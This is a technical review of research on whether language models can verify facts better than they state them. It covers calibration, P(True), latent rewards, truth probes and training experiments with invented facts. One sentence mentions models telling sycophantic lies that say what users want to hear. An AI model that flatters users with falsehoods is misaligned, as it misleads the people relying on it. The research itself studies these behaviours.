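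Kalai and colleagues write that producing valid text is in some sense harder than judging it, because a writer implicitly has to judge every candidate. The factor of 2 mostly reflects the different scales of the two error rates and doesn't mean that writing is twice as hard. Someone guessing at random gets 50% of the verdicts wrong and 99.7% of the birthdays. If δ is zero, the model in the example makes 5.0% as many errors as the guesser in writing and at most 5.3% as many in judging. So on this test a calibrated model can't judge much worse than it writes, though the bound doesn't show that it judges better.

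### The errors a model would write

The guarantee depends heavily on the test's wrong answers being random. Any model with some idea of a person's birthday can easily reject a random wrong date. When a model checks its own work, the wrong dates are harder to reject because they are ones to which it assigns relatively high probability.

Three invented models show how much this matters. Each gets about 5% of birthdays wrong:

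| What the model does | δ | Is-It-Valid items misjudged | Own errors that the classifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 95% of people's birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all dates for the rest | 0 | 2.5% | None |
| Knows 90%, and for the rest gives 50% to the right date and 50% to one wrong date | 0 | 0.01% | All |
| Knows 95%, and is certain of one wrong date for the rest | 5% | 2.5% | All |

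The model in the middle row is perfectly calibrated and makes almost no mistakes on the Is-It-Valid test, because a random wrong date is rarely the one it would write. Yet the classifier accepts every error the model writes. On a test with half right dates and half the model's own errors, the classifier would do no better than guessing. The bound therefore doesn't conflict with the experiments in which models failed to pick out their own mistakes.

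The theorem also assumes error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that errors in real text should lead models to write even more errors, so the assumption doesn't weaken their argument about why models make things up. The assumption matters much more for the guarantee about judging. In the 70/30 example, a well-trained model gives "Sydney" a probability of about 0.3. The threshold is far lower because there are hundreds of wrong cities to choose from, so the classifier accepts "Sydney".

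The bound is uninformative for true-or-false questions, because each has one right answer and one wrong answer, so |*V*|/|*E*| equals 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions that covers them.

Post-training can weaken the guarantee by making δ larger. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

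The result also does not depend on predicting one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues stress that it applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text and, leaving computation aside, they consider the "autocomplete" description statistically unimportant. If they are right, next-token prediction has no special defect here, and a masked or diffusion model with equally good probabilities would have the same guarantee.

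Finally, the observer, not the model, computes the verdict by obtaining the probability, deciding which texts count as plausible and setting the threshold. The theorem doesn't imply that the model would give the same verdict if asked.

### Can a model report its own probabilities?

Hu and Levy tested this with sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet…". Researchers can read the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly, or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same distribution.

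None of the six models did. In one experiment, with 395 pairs of endings, the models had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". Other experiments tested grammar and prediction of the last word of news sentences. The two methods agreed less as the wording of the question moved away from plain continuation, and as the task moved from predicting a word to comparing whole sentences. Direct probabilities generally did better, but there were exceptions. For instance, the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well when asked which of two endings was more likely.

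Hu and Levy compare this to linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. On that view, a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that the model doesn't know the grammar. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they cite, rejects the distinction for language models, arguing that a model's behavior directly reflects its competence. Three of the six models were Flan-T5 models, which learned by filling in hidden stretches of text, so the mismatch isn't unique to next-token prediction.

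A larger study reversed part of the result. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. Models of that size or larger did better when the researchers asked them about the sentences. Song and colleagues suspect that larger, newer models understand the questions better.

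Large models' stated verdicts don't match their probabilities as closely as they would if the models had simply learned to report those probabilities. Using the probabilities and asking for a verdict were both accurate methods, but agreement between them was only about 0.25 as measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. Suppose each method is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share a tenth of them. A κ of 0.25 means they share about a third, so each method is right about most of the sentences the other gets wrong.

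Song and colleagues also tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. They checked whether its stated preferences matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage, either for grammar or for choosing the next word in passages from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. For grammar, the correlation between stated preferences and those implied by the probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. However, they measured it on 294 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them, which would lower it.

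These models seem to answer questions about grammar using something other than the probabilities they use to write. That fits the invented corpus in which people write "Sydney" but answer "No" when asked. Asking a model can therefore also add information, since its answer may reveal an error that its probabilities don't.

### Asking a base model whether an answer is true

Probabilities are a better guide to a model's judgment of grammar than of facts. The sentences in each grammar pair are almost identical, so the effects of length and rare words largely cancel out. Answers to factual questions vary much more in length and wording. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so neither probability measures its confidence that Washington is right.

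In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by showing the model a question and a proposed answer, then asking whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They recorded the probability the model assigned to "(A)", which they call P(True). Most of the work, done at the AI company Anthropic, used base models with up to 52 billion parameters, so it is one of the cleaner tests of what pretraining teaches.

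They began with multiple-choice questions, pairing each right answer with a randomly chosen wrong option. The largest model was well calibrated on these, except for some overconfidence near the extremes. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gave a P(True) of 0.7 were right. In this test, a model trained to predict text gave meaningful verdicts without having been trained to give them.

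The models then had the harder task of judging their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming tasks and a passage-completion test. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50%. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to the boundary of what it rates as valid, which is the same weakness as in the middle row of the birthday table.

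Twenty worked examples in the prompt greatly improved calibration but did much less to improve how well the models separated right answers from wrong ones. So the examples mainly seem to have taught the models how to use the probability scale, and the models could already tell answers apart. Showing a model five of its own attempts at the same question also helped, especially with short answers. But the models became much less accurate when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question, because they rarely chose it. Comparing concrete answers is apparently easier for them than deciding that all of them are wrong.

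Kadavath and colleagues conclude that verification improves faster than generation as models grow. Their evidence is that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than answers in general, and that this advantage grew with model size. But the advantage can grow even if judging doesn't improve. For example, if 5% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 17% of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of 12 percentage points. If 40% of the model's answers are right, 73% of those the same judge accepts will be right, a gain of 33 points. Other measures show that self-evaluation did improve with size in almost all cases, but not that it improved faster than generation.

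The same study tested a model that had been through post-training on human preferences. Its probabilities looked badly calibrated, but flattening them by a single fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. At least in that case, post-training had distorted the scale of the probabilities more than it had removed the information in them.

Asking the model through P(True) beat using the probability of writing an answer in every setting that Gekhman and colleagues tried. In their early experiments, P(True) also worked much better than having the model write a confidence score, whether from 0 to 1, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. A model's stated verdict can therefore look poor because of how researchers ask for it.

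They also had each model sample 1,000 answers to each question and then picked one. Choosing the most probable answer was right 22.3% of the time on average, compared with 13.3% for choosing at random, so the probabilities hold some information even about the model's own errors. But writing the most probable token at each step, with no judging, was right 21.2% of the time. Judging answers by their probability favors whatever the model was most likely to write, so it can't catch the model's most confident mistakes. The samples included at least one right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so a better judge could choose correctly much more often.

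### Is there a reward function in every language model?

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim about probabilities. Developers often train a separate reward model on people's preferences, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. The paper argues that training a separate reward model may be unnecessary because any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a powerful one.

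Their argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behavior and infers the goals that would explain it. They show that one version of this problem has the same solution as next-token prediction. Each token then gets a reward equal to a constant α times the logarithm of its probability, plus a value for the text before the token, minus a value for the text after it. When the rewards for a whole answer are added up, the values in between cancel, leaving

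$$r(\text{answer}) = \alpha \log \hat{p}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) + c(\text{prompt}).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for any two answers to one question. The latent reward therefore ranks answers by their probability, just as the probability-based verdict does. It prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" in the 70/30 example, but for the Volvo bus it prefers "BMW".

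To prove that such a reward is good, Li, Xu and colleagues assume that the people who wrote the training text were pursuing the true reward as well as possible, apart from a fixed degree of randomness. Under this assumption, the better an answer is, the more often people write it. If 70% of writers say "Canberra" and 30% say "Sydney", then "Canberra" must be better by α ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85α. If most writers said "Sydney", the same assumption would make "Sydney" the better answer. The theorem correctly shows that a model whose probabilities are close to the writers' will have preferences close to theirs, but the researchers assume, rather than prove, that more common answers are better.

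The assumption is more reasonable for answers that developers have carefully selected than for the internet at large. Even then, the guarantee is weak for long texts. It limits the difference between the true and inferred preferences to

$$\frac{\alpha H \varepsilon}{2},$$

where *H* is the maximum length in tokens and ε is the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any context. The difference can't exceed 1 in any case. For answers of 200 tokens with α = 1, the limit is informative only if ε is below 0.01, so one badly predicted token anywhere would make it useless.

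Li, Xu and colleagues also treat the probability of "Yes" after "Is the answer correct?" as a special case of their reward. But a model can give "Sydney" a high probability and still answer "No" when asked if it is correct. Their theory then supports both verdicts and gives no way to choose between them.

Their main experiment used RM-Bench, a set of paired answers in which one is better. These are the percentages of pairs that four methods ordered correctly:

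| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Asking about each answer | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Asking which is better | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

On average, the latent reward did as well as the trained reward model, but most of its lead over asking the model came from chat. On math and code, where one answer is more likely to be plainly wrong, it was only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and on the hard pairs it was no better than guessing. Asking the model about each answer worked better on both math and the hard pairs.

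The figures for the untrained methods are also inconsistent. The Skywork model's average is 70.1 whether taken over subjects or levels of difficulty, but the average for asking about each answer is 60.5 over subjects and 64.6 over difficulty. Asking about each answer also scores only 36.8% on code, well below chance, possibly because ties or unusable replies counted as mistakes.

The first three rows come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show what next-token prediction alone taught it. The model is also small, and Song and colleagues found that reading probabilities works better than asking questions for models of this size. A larger model might give the opposite result.

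The reward also changes with the instructions. It ordered 77% of academic pairs correctly when the prompt described academic preferences, but only 32% of the same pairs when the prompt was about literature and art. This flexibility is useful if people want different things, but it makes the reward look like a prediction of what a certain kind of writer would say, as one would expect from the training objective.

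Li, Xu and colleagues also used the latent reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with another copy of the same model supplying the scores. The trained model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the example they show, the original model fails to solve the problem, drifts into nonsense and starts writing Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from more typical and orderly writing rather than from better judgment of the mathematics. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way might reward itself for errors that fit its learned patterns.

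Training on people's preferences doesn't fully solve the problem if the scores still come from probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two kinds of reward model that can share the same language model, preference data and loss. One computes its score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the other from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The first often generalizes worse, especially to unfamiliar data, because it relies more on superficial features of the tokens.

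The paper explains this by following a single training step, with the activations held fixed. When the score is computed from the activations, learning that one answer is better changes the scores of other answers according to how similar their activations are. The scores of two answers that say the same thing in different words can therefore rise together, if the model represents them similarly. When the score is computed from probabilities, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share, so the score of a good answer that is worded differently may rise only a little or even fall. Unlike a base model, these models were trained on preferences, but the comparison suggests that a model's activations may support better judgments than the probabilities computed from them.

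## Why would predicting text teach a model to separate true from false?

Linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. It isn't obvious why pretraining would produce this signal, since the training text doesn't label statements as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests an explanation called the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can give "flat" a higher probability after "the Earth is", which lowers its loss.

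*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) had already proposed that models group writers with similar features into "personas", some more truthful than others. If so, a model could identify an unreliable writer by style alone. Ravfogel and colleagues removed all stylistic differences from their main experiments to test whether a model would still learn to tell true from false.

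### Do false statements cluster?

One test of the hypothesis on existing text used a dataset of articles in which each event mention is labeled for whether the event happened. Of about 71,000 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice that.

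But "certain-false" marks an event that, according to the text, did not happen, and a statement about such an event can still be true. In *MAVEN-FACT*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge events from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time". The stop is certain-false, but the sentence may be true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *MAVEN* that the articles come from Wikipedia, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news.

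So the check shows that events that didn't happen cluster, as they would in an article about a canceled concert tour, but it provides very little evidence about whether false claims cluster. The hypothesis is still plausible, because some writers and websites are much less reliable than others, but testing it properly would require fact-checked statements from many kinds of web page.

### A world of four-token texts

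The main experiments use an artificial language in which every text has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The first two are a subject and an attribute, such as "the capital of France" and "Paris". The last two are another subject and attribute, such as "Churchill's nationality" and "British". Each subject *x* has one right attribute, *g*(*x*).

A hidden variable *T* determines whether a text is truthful. With probability ρ (rho), *T* is 1 and both attributes are right. Otherwise *T* is 0, and the program that writes the texts picks both attributes at random from *N* possibilities. The model is not given *T*, and the only clue is whether the first attribute is right.

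Suppose a model has memorized every right attribute and now has to predict *y′*. If it ignores *T*, the best it can do is give the right attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly. If it knows *T*, it can be certain of the right attribute in truthful texts and spread its probability over all *N* attributes in the others. When *N* is large, these are the losses:

| | Truthful text (probability ρ) | Random text (probability 1 − ρ) |
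|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores *T* | −log ρ | log *N* − log(1 − ρ) |
| Model that knows *T* | 0 | log *N* |

Subtracting the second row from the first and averaging over the two kinds of text gives the saving:

$$-\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho).$$

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. With base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit, which equals 0.69 nats.

If 80% of texts are truthful, a model that ignores *T* has an extra loss of 0.32 bits on each truthful text and 2.32 bits on each random one, for an average of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. If 99% are truthful, the extra losses are 0.014 and 6.64 bits, and the average is 0.08 bits. A model that uses *T* saves this average, which peaks at one bit when half the texts are truthful and falls to zero when all of them are.

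A model can get nearly all of this saving just by checking the first attribute, because a random attribute is right only one time in *N*. The saving is available in every text, whereas the saving from solving the detective novel comes once per book. At 0.08 bits per text, a model would save as much over 37 texts as it would by naming the murderer among eight suspects.

### How one layer can check a fact

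A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens to that vector. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer, which in the simplest version just averages what the tokens contribute. It learned the following contributions:

1. A subject adds its stored attribute and subtracts itself. "France" contributes +Paris − France.
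2. An attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. "Paris" contributes +France − Paris, and "Rome" contributes +Italy − Rome.

The terms of the sum all cancel after "France Paris", but after "France Rome" they leave +Paris − France + Italy − Rome. The sum therefore compares the attribute stored in the model with the one in the text, and a mismatch produces a longer vector.

A linear probe can't detect this directly. The leftover terms point in a different direction for each wrong pair, with the right pairs in the middle, so no flat boundary puts all the right pairs on one side and all the wrong pairs on the other. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model, no linear separation exists at the first attribute until the next step, normalization, divides each vector by its length.

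The vector also contains a fixed marker for the token's position in the text. Suppose every contribution has a strength of 2. In the symmetric case the paper analyzes, the vector at the first attribute then has length √2 after a right pair and √6 after a wrong one. Normalization shrinks the marker from 1 to 0.71 after a right pair and to 0.41 after a wrong one, so a probe can separate right pairs from wrong ones using the marker alone.

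Normalization also affects what the model predicts next. When the first pair is right, the stored answer for the second subject gets a high probability. When the first pair is wrong, the leftover terms make the vector longer, so normalization shrinks the part that favors the stored answer. The stored attribute left over from the first pair also competes with that answer. The model therefore gives the stored answer a lower probability, which is correct here because a random attribute probably comes next. Training rewards the model for detecting the first error only because doing so helps it predict the next one.

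### Facts first, truth later

In a version where training could adjust the whole network, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, the model learned in two phases. It memorized the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 texts. At that point it gave the right attribute a probability near 1 even in texts where the first attribute was wrong. Linear separation of true from false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, of which about 10,000 were false. The probability the model gave the right attribute in false texts fell at about the same time.

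The order makes sense because a model can't compare an attribute with a stored fact until it has stored that fact. The second phase came later when false texts were rarer, but it still came when only one text in a thousand was false. With no false texts, the fully trained model never developed the separation. The simpler model did, but its attention was fixed, so it couldn't learn to ignore the first pair. At least in this small world, a model that learns where to attend needs some false texts in training to develop the separation.

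Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases when they trained small transformers on English sentences about facts such as where people work. They built the clustering into the data by pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. They also trained each model on only one kind of fact, which leaves open whether a single signal would cover several kinds.

### Signs of the same thing in pretrained models

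To look for these effects in a model trained on ordinary text, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which language a person speaks. The model assigned the correct language in the next sentence 4.55 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. A linear classifier could also separate true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the model's middle and late layers.

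They then subtracted the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at one layer. This tended to make the right answer more probable, even after false sentences. So the direction that separates true from false can affect what the model writes.

The hypothesis predicts the drop after false sentences, but so do other explanations. Language models are good at continuing patterns, including lists of wrong answers. A model could have learned this general skill from text in which false claims don't cluster.

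Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout pretraining, allows a check on timing. These are some of the results on a statement that followed either true or false ones:

| Training step | Right answer is the top choice | Extra entropy after false context | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
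| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three measures rise together for most of training. Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases, since the entropy gap keeps growing after memorization slows. They suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. But they found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia. The signal builds gradually over many layers, so the toy model's mechanism may not be the one large models use.

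### What other probes find

The signal that separates true from false seems to come mainly from pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the direction that separates them in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to two post-trained versions. This direction flipped their answers between "true" and "false" about as well as their own directions did. In Mistral 7B, too, using the base model's direction instead of the post-trained model's own made very little difference. If post-training had created the signal, the base model's direction shouldn't have worked.

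*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that post-training changes how models represent truth, apparently moving sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, further from other kinds of lie. The paper also finds that models have multiple truth directions, some of which work across many subjects, some across a few and some in only one.

A mechanism that looks up stored facts should fail when there is nothing to look up. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports roughly this. Truth directions were reliable mainly when a statement could be checked by recalling a fact, and broke down when the model had to compute and store intermediate results. They also depended on the layer and on whether the prompt asked the model to assess correctness. This matters for using models as judges because the difficult cases, such as proofs and code, usually involve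 more than recall.

Some errors may be detectable from the answer alone. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that the signal probes detect has two sources. One is information that passes from the question to the answer, as in the toy model, and the other is the generated answer itself. The researchers tested this in 12 models, six of them base models, partly by blocking information from the question's key words and seeing how the probes' predictions changed.

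The signal also depends on wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or reordered them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements but did worse as the statements became less like typical training text. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline can't just mean that the old probes failed to transfer. The decline also occurred for exam questions that the model had answered correctly. On the simple statements, P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is true, was even less robust than probing.

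*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that more capable models represent truth more strongly, especially in negated statements, though some models lack a consistent truth direction. Its probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on question answering. These results are more encouraging than those on altered wording. However, Haller and colleagues found no sign that larger Llama models were more robust, and some signs that they were less so.

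### True or merely common?

Like the inequality from Kalai and colleagues, the toy model counts against the idea that a model can't learn to judge without correctness labels. But in the toy world, "true" just means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. The false attributes are random, so none of them appears as often as the true one.

Now suppose every untruthful text followed the same popular myth, so that each subject had one right attribute and one mythical one. A model that didn't use *T* would give them probabilities of ρ and 1 − ρ, for an average loss of *H*₂(ρ), while a model that used *T* would have no loss. The saving is the same as before, so the loss rewards separating the two kinds of text just as strongly, but it doesn't identify which kind is true. If 80% of texts followed the myth, the saving would still be 0.72 bits, and the model would presumably treat the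 myth as the fact.

Krestnikov provides some evidence that learnable errors are a problem. In one experiment, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters trained on wrong answers drawn from the same set of possible errors, and only the program's method of choosing among them varied. When the models could learn the rule for choosing the error, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from about 55% to about 43%. Copying the frequencies in the training data would have given 50%. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than the particular error chosen.

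Larger models can also confuse what is true with what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested snapshots of OLMo 3 from general pretraining. The prompt gave labeled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, and the model then had to label surprising truths (e.g. a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there) and common misconceptions. A model that had only learned what sounds true would get these wrong.

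During training, the models repeatedly switched between tracking truth and tracking what sounds true, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which one a model uses. If so, a probe that works on obvious statements could be detecting either truth or what sounds true.

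### From an internal signal to a stated verdict

The toy model has no words for "true" and "false", and training never rewards it for labeling texts as false. It uses its internal signal of whether a text is true only to adjust the next prediction. A large model's pretraining data includes written judgments about what is true or false, but the model would still have to learn to connect those judgments to its internal signal.

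The evidence is mixed on whether a model's internal truth signal affects what it says. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* shows that changing the signal can flip a model's stated verdict, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that the most general truth directions may have no causal effect on whether a model's output is true.

Gekhman and colleagues found cases in which a probe detected knowledge that didn't reach the model's output. For 9% of questions, their probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't written the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the model's attempts gave 23.7% correct answers, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary output. Adding the missing right answers by hand raised this to 32.0%. However, these models had been through post-training, and the researchers gave the probe labels that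 pretraining lacks.

Such knowledge may be easier to draw out than it seems. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the passage leading up to each one. When asked ordinary questions without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

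Models were also worse at answering reversed questions, such as which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. But they were no worse at picking the right answer to a reversed question from several options. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt could bring out some of the knowledge that seems accessible only to a probe. If so, a model that gives a wrong verdict may have stored the fact but be able to state it only when the question resembles the text it learned from.

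## Which comes first in training, recognizing a fact or stating it?

Calderon and colleagues found that models can pick out some answers they can't recall. To see how this difference arises during training, researchers need to know which texts the model learned each fact from. This is almost impossible to know for real facts, which may appear anywhere among trillions of tokens. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) solves this problem by using invented facts.

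### Learning 150 invented facts

Davidson and colleagues used language models to create 25 facts in each of six areas, such as medicine, politics and religion. One fact is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Ten sentences stated each fact in different words, for a total of 1,500. The researchers then trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

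They tested the models after every pass through the training sentences. To test production, they asked for the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. To test verdicts, they showed the same question with the answer "Hoibalbali" and asked whether it was correct, then separately whether it was incorrect, so a model that replied "True" to everything would be right half the time. The training sentences contained no questions or verdicts.

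All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. At some points in training, they verified facts with accuracy well above chance but could state almost none of the answers. More training usually closed the gap, and did so faster in the larger models, but Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss could fall steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't have noticed the gap.

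This is the reverse of what the comparative reading predicts. One likely reason is that to give a verdict, the model only has to choose between two words, and the name is already in the prompt. To state the answer, it has to produce every token of the name. If a name has five tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, it will write the whole name only about 33% of the time.

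However, the false claims in this experiment were easy to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked whether Hoibalbali cures a real disease, such as malaria. They didn't ask whether it cures another invented disease, because they thought that question had no well-defined answer. The models rejected the false claims about as well as they had before training, which shows that they hadn't begun to associate Hoibalbali with every disease. But they could have rejected these claims using what they had already learned about the real diseases. To accept the true claims, they only had to detect that two strange names belonged together. A harder test would have offered the cure for one invented disease as the cure for another.

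### What later training erases

The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed. Their accuracy in judging those facts declined more slowly and then leveled off, remaining higher in larger models and in models trained longer on the invented facts.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern with real facts. After fine-tuning on a single domain, a model's score on TriviaQA, where it must state the answer, fell from 65% to 44%. Its multiple-choice scores on MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, stayed the same or rose slightly. The tests cover different facts, so the comparison is looser than the one with invented facts.

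The way models learn facts may also explain part of the lag in stating them. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model invented biographies. One model trained first on statements about everyone, then on questions and answers about half the people. The other trained on the same material mixed together. On questions about the remaining people, the second model scored over 38 percentage points higher. Davidson and colleagues' models learned their facts from statements alone, so mixing in some questions might have helped them state the facts sooner.

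### When a fact changes

In the third experiment, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to replace the old answer with a new one. The models soon produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

The loss explains the difference. Suppose a model has learned to complete "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is" with "Hoibalbali", and is then trained on sentences that end with a different name. The probabilities of all next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of the new name lowers that of the old one. The model stops writing the old answer even though it has seen no text in which that answer is described as wrong. But no new sentence makes "False" more likely after a question about Hoibalbali, so the model can still judge the old answer true.

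This is the clearest support for the argument from the objective, though the rest of the study counts against it. Missing labels would hurt verdicts more than answers because raising the probability of the new answer lowers that of the old one, but learning to say "yes, the new answer is right" doesn't by itself make "yes, the old answer is right" less likely. Such labels are often missing from real text too, since news of a change often leaves out what it replaced.

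The problem may still lie more in the training text than in the loss. Next-token prediction on a sentence such as "Hoibalbali does not cure Blue Striped Axzazari" would push the model toward changing its verdict, but the researchers didn't add any such sentences. Accepting both answers is also reasonable for some facts, since a disease can have two cures and a sentence about the second doesn't refute the first.

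A test on real data avoids that ambiguity. Only one song can hold a given position on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, in a given week. The researchers asked models whether a song held a particular position, sometimes naming a random song from the top 10 and sometimes the song that held the position a few weeks earlier or later. The odds that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 correctly rejected a song were about 42% lower for songs from nearby weeks than for random ones, after adjusting for the year and the number of weeks. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they were about 37% lower. The effect was largest for songs only one week away. This resembles the multi-verse state, but a model that simply had imprecise information about dates would make the same mistakes.

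### Two people and a basketball score

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024: S&P 500 closing values, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. People write a great deal about the stock market, less about individual games and very little about old lottery draws. Models did best on the stock index and worst on the lottery, and did better on recent events than on older ones. A model could both state and verify some facts and could do neither for others. Many facts fell in between, where the model could verify them but not state them.

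NBA games from around 2013 fall in this middle range. GPT 5.4 stated the score correctly 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, which the researchers made by changing the true scores by up to 10 points. The margins of error are 5 to 7 percentage points.

Now suppose Alice and Bob disagree about one of these games, and Alice is right. They ask GPT 5.4 about each score separately. If its two verdicts are independent, the possible results are:

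| GPT 5.4's verdicts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

When the model accepts exactly one score, that score is Alice's about 97% of the time. This assumes the verdicts are independent, which they may not be, since a model that tends to agree would accept both scores more often. But however the verdicts are related, the first row exceeds the second by 68 percentage points (80% + 88% − 100%), so Alice has a large advantage.

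The researchers compare asking for the score directly to a coin flip, which is a little misleading because the model isn't choosing between Alice's score and Bob's. It states Alice's score half the time, and most of its wrong answers would probably match neither of them. Asking for two verdicts still settles the argument more often than asking for the score directly.

A second model would help less than one might hope. On stock prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both rejected the same true value 2.3 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated, and both accepted the same false value 3.3 times as often.

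### How much of the gap is chance?

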